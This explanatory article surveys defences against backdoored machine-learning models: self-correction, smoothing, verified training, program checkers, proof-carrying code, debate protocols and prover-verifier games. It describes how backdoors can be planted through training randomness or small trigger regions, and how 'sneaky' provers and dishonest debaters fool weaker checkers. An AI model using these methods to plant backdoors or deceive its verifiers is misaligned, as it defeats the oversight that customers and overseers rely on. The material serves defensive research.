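The global method applies to inputs of n yes-or-no facts, written as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the facts. For example, a bank might approve a loan if the applicant meets at least two of three conditions, which is

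f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The sum is 1 if all three facts are +1 or if exactly one of them is −1. The weights are called Fourier coefficients, and a function is τ-heavy if every non-zero coefficient is at least τ in size. Here τ is ½.

Suppose an application contains 1,000 facts, so that there are 2^1000 possible products. The checker proceeds in two stages:

1. It uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all the products with large coefficients by querying the supplied model on inputs of its choice.
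2. It puts the model aside and estimates the coefficient of each product on the list from its own labelled applications. The new model is the sum of these products with the estimated weights.

The algorithm takes only a list of products from the supplied model, and the generator can't change that list without making the model inaccurate. The theorem allows the model to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is 1 in 576 in this example. An error rate this low can shift each coefficient by at most 1/6. This keeps the four real coefficients above 1/3 and all the others below 1/6, so the algorithm finds the same four products whether or not the model has a backdoor.

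The new model's error rate is guaranteed to be at most about 0.7%, slightly more than four times the limit for the old one. The bank could probably learn a rule this simple without help. Mitigation saves more computation for more complicated rules, such as decision trees of depth up to log₂ n. With 1,024 facts, a standard learning method takes on the order of 1,024^10 steps, or about 10^30, whereas mitigation's running time grows only as a fixed power of n. But the supplied model must then be wrong on no more than about 1 input in 38 million, and the bank would need over 100 million labelled applications to confirm that.

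### Correcting one answer

The local methods apply when the answer is a number, such as a price, and the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The inputs must be spread evenly over a convex region, which is one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The trick for bits fails here, because subtracting a random point from x may give a point outside the region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use points on a line instead:

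1. Pick a random point in the region, and draw a line from x through it to the edge.
2. Pick a second point on that line, at a distance chosen so that this point, taken by itself, is also spread evenly over the region.
3. Ask the model for its answers at both points, and extend the straight line through these answers back to x.
4. Repeat, and take the median of the results.

Suppose the two points are at distances 0.9 and 0.8 from x, and the model's answers are 5.9 and 5.8. The answers fall by 0.1 over a distance of 0.1, so the estimate at x is 5. If the second answer were too high by 0.01, the estimate would be too high by 0.09.

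This magnification of errors grows with the number of input variables, n, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. With 100 variables, half of all second points fall in the last 0.7% of the line, so the two points are usually close together and far from x. To guarantee an answer within δ, the supplied model must be within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. For example, a model that predicts house prices from 100 measurements would have to be within $5 on 99% of houses for the method to guarantee answers within $10,000. The true prices would also have to follow a linear formula that closely.

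The number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of inputs. By the paper's formulas, 9,600 queries keep the chance of failure to about one in 800,000. The method needs labelled examples only for the accuracy test, whereas fitting a linear function from scratch takes at least about n of them. For 100 inputs, that is so few that a bank would do better to fit its own function, so the method makes sense only when n is very large or labels are very scarce.

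The generator can still choose where the answer falls within the allowed error. A second version of the method prevents it from pushing the average answer up or down, provided the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric. This version estimates the bias by comparing the model with some labelled examples, then subtracts it. It also magnifies errors less, but the proof of this applies only when n is unrealistically large.

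For a polynomial of degree d, the checker queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the answers. The errors grow much faster. For a quadratic function of 100 inputs, the theorem requires the supplied model to be about 4 billion times as accurate as the checker's answers need to be. A better proof might reduce this factor, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that it must grow steeply with d if the checker is to recover the polynomial's own value at x. In a ball of radius 1 with 100 dimensions, the quadratic function 1 − |x|² is below 0.1 at 99.5% of points but equals 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 would look fairly accurate, and its answers would not reveal the function's value at the centre.

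### Why the structure has to be in the true labels

A generator who knows that the checker relies on some property of the model can build a backdoored model that has it. The generator can't change the relation between the inputs and their true labels, so these methods rely on that relation instead. The checker still has to assume that the relation has the form these methods require, and the guarantee is lost if it doesn't.

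Without such structure, mitigation has no advantage over learning. If each input's true label were an independent coin toss, answers about other inputs would reveal nothing about x. A checker could do no better than remember every answer and guess the rest. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that ordinary labelled examples would then be about as useful as queries to the model, even if the model were perfect. They also cite a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that black-box mitigation can't generally beat learning if it must work for every distribution of inputs. Their own methods avoid this limit by assuming that all inputs are equally likely.

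Self-correcting an image classifier would require a rule for calculating the label of one photograph from the labels of other, randomly chosen ones. Nobody knows a suitable rule for photographs or text. Adding a random pattern to a picture of a cat, as in the method for bits, produces an image that looks like noise and has no correct label. A classifier's good score on real photographs is also weak evidence of how it will label such images. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether common kinds of real data have the structure the results require.

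### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing needs less knowledge of the true function. The checker makes several copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. If a trigger differs only slightly from an ordinary input, the noisy copies of the two will be similar, so the averages will be close.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any model, however maliciously designed, if the trigger's change to the input is small compared with the noise. With normally distributed noise, we can calculate the worst case exactly. Suppose the model's answers lie between 0 and 1, the noise on each number in the input has standard deviation σ, and the trigger moves the input a distance D. The average answers with and without the trigger can then differ by at most 2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

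| D/σ | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.95 |

In the earlier payslip example, the signature changes about 256 pixels by one step each, a distance of √256, or 16. To limit its effect to 0.04 in the worst case, the bank would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 160. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so that much noise would make the scan unreadable. In practice, far less noise would invalidate the signature, unless the adversary has added an error-correcting code.

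Smoothing also makes the model less accurate, because it blurs real distinctions along with malicious ones. Suppose a bank offers a special loan to people who earn between $30,000 and $32,000. If the noise on income has a standard deviation of $5,000, only about 16% of the noisy copies of an application with an income of $31,000 fall in that range, so a majority vote would refuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy stays small if the true function and the distribution of inputs are smooth enough, but the loss grows with the noise. The bank can measure it on labelled applications before choosing how much noise to add.

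An adversary who knows σ can design triggers that change the input by much more than σ. Someone might notice a change this large in a photograph, but a loan application has many fields that nobody checks closely. According to Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, an adversary who wants to favour a particular customer can do something even easier and make the classifier approve that customer's application and everything near it. All the noisy copies then get the same malicious answer, and the affected region is too small to show up in an accuracy test. Self-correction resists this attack because it spreads its queries over the whole input space instead of clustering them around the suspicious input.

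### Proof that the agreed training took place

A bank that knows exactly how it wants its model trained can demand proof that the provider followed its instructions. The provider publishes commitments, which are short codes that fix the training data and starting weights without revealing them. It then trains the model and produces a cryptographic proof that each update follows from the committed data by the agreed rules. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the provider uses a disallowed example, skips or reorders updates, or changes training settings such as the learning rate.

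This isn't enough if the provider picks the random numbers, because tampering with these alone can plant a backdoor, as in the cosine network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it generated them properly, or that a group of servers generate them together.

Joint generation uses coin flipping, a protocol that Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. With two parties, it can work like this:

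1. The bank and the provider each pick a random string of bits in private.
2. Each sends the other a commitment to its string.
3. Both reveal their strings and check them against the commitments.
4. They add the strings bit by bit, so that 0110 and 1011 give 1101.

The result is random if at least one of the two strings is. The commitments prevent the provider from waiting for the bank's string and then choosing its own to produce the result it wants. The bank should reject the delivery if the provider refuses to reveal its string, because otherwise the provider could restart until it got numbers it liked. Joint generation is also useful when customers or regulators rely on the model and don't trust the bank to supply the random numbers alone.

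Verified training works only if the bank can specify the training procedure. Many customers hire a provider because they don't know which data, architecture or settings to use. A provider who makes those choices could build a backdoor into the specification and then prove they followed it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it open.

### What such proofs cost

Proofs of training are still slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews proof systems for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 10,000-step run that takes 20 to 40 minutes would take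 two to four weeks on one processor.

Much of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. Ordinary training uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which the processors have special circuits for, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also cover every intermediate value. For one step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this adds up to about 2.9 terabytes of memory, and the work fits on a single processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

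A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't cover the original model's training, so the model could already contain a backdoor. Proving the original training would mean covering far more steps, each of which updates all the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving a single use of a model, partly because training takes so long and involves randomness.

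Some proofs require less computation but certify less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof that a model with committed weights reaches a claimed score on a public set of inputs. According to Xia and colleagues, the computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and one 512-token input takes about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof keeps the weights secret but tests only accuracy, so a backdoored model can pass.

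The bank could also have a second provider repeat the training with the same data and random numbers, then compare the two sets of weights bit for bit, much as developers compare independent builds of a program. This roughly doubles the cost of training instead of multiplying it by 1,000. If the weights differ, a referee can look for the first step where the two training runs diverge and rerun only that step. This works only if at least one provider is honest and both eliminate the small rounding differences that can arise when the same training runs on different hardware.

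## Making the generator prove that its work is sound

A proof that the provider followed the agreed training procedure doesn't show how the resulting model behaves. A checker can also ask the generator to prove something about the work itself, for example that a program never reads memory it isn't allowed to read. The generator then has the harder task of producing the proof, and the checker only has to verify it. How far this approach can go depends partly on whether checking work is easier than producing it, and AI safety researchers disagree about that.

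### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposes that AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe while people concentrate on evaluating it. This would work only if evaluation is easier than generation, and he argues that it is in many fields. For example, customers can compare phones they couldn't build. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours. Reviewing one takes about 12, yet review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

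That figure is weak evidence about hidden flaws. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee would notice a falsified result.

Leike himself warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. He mentions backdoors an AI system could plant by controlling only the randomness in training, as in the cosine network. He adds that if reviewers don't dare run suspicious code, rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw.

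John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people get the impression that verification is easier from problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

Some replies to Wentworth point out that a customer can send back any program that is too hard to follow instead of judging it. This works against a careless supplier, but an adversary will send a program that looks easy to follow, as the winners of the underhanded code contests did.

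Another reply argues that AI reviewers could point out flaws, since people can usually confirm a flaw once they are shown it. The contest entries support this, because most of their tricks are easy to understand once explained. The same reply asks for an example of software whose vulnerability is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. The obfuscated classifier of Christiano and colleagues is close to such an example, though artificial, because even a checker who has the trigger can't feasibly tell that the answer is wrong. A more practical problem is that confirming the reported flaws doesn't rule out others.

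| Claim | What it concerns | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| This matrix product is correct | One output | Easy |
| This line lets an attacker in | One flaw | Usually easy once someone reports it |
| No input makes this program misbehave | All inputs | Impossible in general, but feasible with a suitable proof |

Leike's examples mostly concern single outputs, while Wentworth's objection concerns all inputs, so both can be right. A formal proof helps because it is a single object that anyone can check line by line, even when the claim it proves covers all inputs. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes this advantage precise by showing, in a general model, that discovering true statements about programs is harder than checking statements that somebody has supplied.

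### Checking one answer at a time

A customer who can't verify a whole program may still be able to verify each answer it gives. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) calls a procedure that does this a program checker. The checker receives a program P, an input x and the answer P(x), and it may run P on other inputs. It must almost always accept if P is correct on every input, and almost always object if P(x) is wrong. If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept or object.

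The classic example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. A supplier multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and delivers the product C. The usual way of multiplying takes about n³ steps, but the customer can check C without repeating it:

1. Pick a list r of n random bits after the supplier has delivered C.
2. Multiply B by r, and multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if the two results differ.

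Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier delivers a C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), the customer gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, which reveals the error. The list (1, 1) also reveals it, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't.

A wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. Once the customer has drawn all the other bits of r, at most one of the two values for bit j can make the product of row i and r equal zero. Twenty independent tests therefore miss an error with probability at most 2^-20, about one in a million. For n = 10,000, the twenty tests take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion for the full multiplication.

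The bound holds for every wrong C, so a malicious supplier does no better than a careless one, provided it doesn't know r in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column.

Self-correction also uses random queries, but it recovers the right answer, whereas a program checker only detects a wrong one. Both need an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for a matrix product but not for a loan decision. A program checker tests only the answer, so a program that multiplies correctly but secretly copies the customer's files would pass.

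### Code that comes with a proof

To cover all inputs, the generator can prove that the program obeys a rule. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this for operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, sometimes has to run code from strangers, for instance a filter that decides which network packets to keep. Their method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

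1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, such as "the filter may read the packet but nothing outside it".
2. The supplier delivers the filter in machine code, together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel works out from the delivered instructions exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. The kernel checks every step of the proof, and runs the filter only if all of them are valid.

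Suppose the packet occupies n bytes starting at address p, and the filter reads byte i after testing that 0 ≤ i < n. The proof must show that whenever 0 ≤ i < n, the address p + i lies between p and p + n − 1. This follows by adding p to each part of the test. The statement covers every packet, but the kernel only has to check that one step. If the supplier leaves out the test, the statement to prove becomes false, so no valid proof exists.

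The kernel doesn't need to know or trust the supplier. Necula emphasises in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the untrusted supplier must provide the proof, while the kernel can check it quickly without cryptography or outside help. The kernel rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

### What people still have to review

With a proof, the checker examines whatever the proof relies on instead of the program. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system in which people have to trust the safety policy, which in this design includes a description of what each machine instruction does, and a small C program that checks proofs and then loads and runs the code. Together they come to fewer than 2,700 lines.

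Small size matters because any bug in these lines could let an unsafe program through. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* cites a study of early web browsers that ran Java, which found about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 2,700 lines would still contain about one bug. But people can study so little code very closely, and the designers avoided software libraries so that reviewers could examine even the machine code.

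The description of the hardware can also be wrong. In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel heated a computer's memory chips with a 50-watt lamp until stored bits began to flip. They had written a Java program that obeyed every rule of the language but could exploit a single flipped bit to take control of the software running it. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents can't rule out such an attack.

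In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington reported 16 bugs in three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unproved code that connected the systems to the outside world, not in the protocols the proofs covered. An adversarial generator would look for flaws in the same places.

### When the specification is too weak

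A specification can leave out something the checker cares about. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

John Meacham's winning entry in the 2008 Underhanded C Contest shows how an adversary could use such a gap. The task was to black out part of an image. A natural specification is that every pixel in the rectangle has the value zero and every other pixel keeps its value. Meacham's program meets this specification because it writes the blacked-out values as 000, 00 or 0, which all mean zero. A stronger specification would require that two images that differ only inside the rectangle produce identical files. His program fails the stronger specification because the number of digits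 reveals how bright each pixel was.

Similarly, a proof that every GnuPG signature passes verification would not reveal the predictable nonces in Joseph Birr-Pixton's contest entry. A specialist still has to write into the specification that nonces must be unpredictable, though this is less work than reviewing all the code.

Proofs by AI systems have already exposed a mismatch of this kind in mathematics. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, a formal statement of problem 124 from a public list of Paul Erdős's questions. The problem asks which whole numbers are sums of powers of certain bases. Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. It reportedly took about six hours to find the proof, and Lean checked it in about a minute.

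Aristotle's proof was valid, but it solved an easier version of the problem and left open the one that mathematicians had considered difficult. Erdős had stated the problem in several papers with different conditions. The version on the list allowed the sums to include 1, the zeroth power of any base, and with 1 allowed, the result follows fairly easily from a known theorem.

Nobody intended to deceive in this case, and mathematicians noticed the difference within days because many of them were interested in the result. An adversary could look for such a weakness deliberately, or introduce one if it also writes the specification. The checker should therefore write the specification itself, or at least review it as carefully as it would have reviewed the code.

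Many requirements are too vague to formalise. A bank can't write down exactly which applicants deserve a loan. It could specify that more debt never turns a refusal into an approval, but a trigger could still use the application's other fields.

### Proof by questioning

Some claims have no short written proof, but a checker can still test them by asking questions. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a prover with great computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier. The verifier must almost always accept a true claim from an honest prover and almost always reject a false one, whatever the prover does.

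Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and links, G and H, differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. For 20 points, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 relabellings to rule out. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so the prover has to guess. The chance that a false claim passes 20 rounds is about one in a million.

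Most claims about programs don't have such a convenient test. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The author of the change traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one library call. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

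If the debaters halve the disputed part of a billion-step calculation each round, they can narrow the dispute to a single step in 30 rounds. But the critic must know which half contains the error.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit that requirement. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large secret primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors.

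The dishonest debater, Alice, nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. If he picks an interval that contains no factor, he loses. If he looks only for the smaller factor, he has a one in ten chance of picking the right interval in each round and a one in a million chance of doing so six times in a row.

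Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning her wouldn't reveal it. Such arguments also arose in experiments without anyone designing them. One remedy from 2024 is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, but this loses the advantage of examining only a small part.

The 2025 protocol instead lets Bob express uncertainty:

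1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. The rules compare Bob's new estimates with his earlier one. Alice earns points if they disagree and she has correctly predicted whether the earlier estimate was too high or too low.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with it.
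5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

In the example, Bob can say that each interval has a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. To score, Alice has to identify an interval for which this estimate is wrong, and she can't. If she picks one at random, Bob's estimate is probably off by only 0.1, and after another such round it is probably off by only 0.01. Bob can therefore defeat the argument without finding the flaw.

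### Assumptions behind the protocol

Bob could also use this tactic against an honest argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for a correct argument only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a sceptic has to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is far less stable. If Bob claims that exactly one unknown step is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

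The claim that a program contains no backdoor resembles the chain, because a single bad line makes it false. An honest programmer might be unable to win such a debate unless the evidence for the program overlaps, as it would with many independent tests. When no stable argument is available, the protocol errs towards rejecting the claim, which is safe but limits how useful the protocol is for detecting hidden flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support precise mathematical subclaims with Lean proofs and use debate for the rest.

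The guarantee has other limits:

- The honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion that comes up.
- Bob may need much more computation than Alice. The bound grows as 2^(3q) with the number of subclaims q, a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims.
- The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't exclude a rare wrong verdict, and an adversary needs only one.

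The original preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later became coauthors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well the protocol would work with real language models.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

In a simpler approach, the generator learns to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small language model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky"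 prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They repeated this over several rounds, each time adding the new solutions to the verifier's training data.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution is tidy and detailed, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons needed from three to four, and each person's share from $75 to $100.

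The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, using three reward schemes. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget. A verifier with a thousandth of the budget remained vulnerable to two of the schemes until the fifth round. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because a prover so similar to it could predict its mistakes.

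The researchers also gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. When training rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for the contractors to judge. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds of training with the verifier.

The evidence on deception is weaker. In a pilot study with ten contractors, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues call their own study potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

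Training for checkable solutions also lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their tests with small models, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the pair 56.9%. A single prover trained roughly as in 2024 reached only 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

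Both studies used problems with known answers, which let the researchers label every solution as right or wrong. A backdoored program gives the right answer on ordinary tests, so a verifier would learn nothing about the backdoor from those labels. Trainers could plant flaws themselves, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT, but the verifier might then learn to recognise only the kinds of flaw the trainers had thought of.
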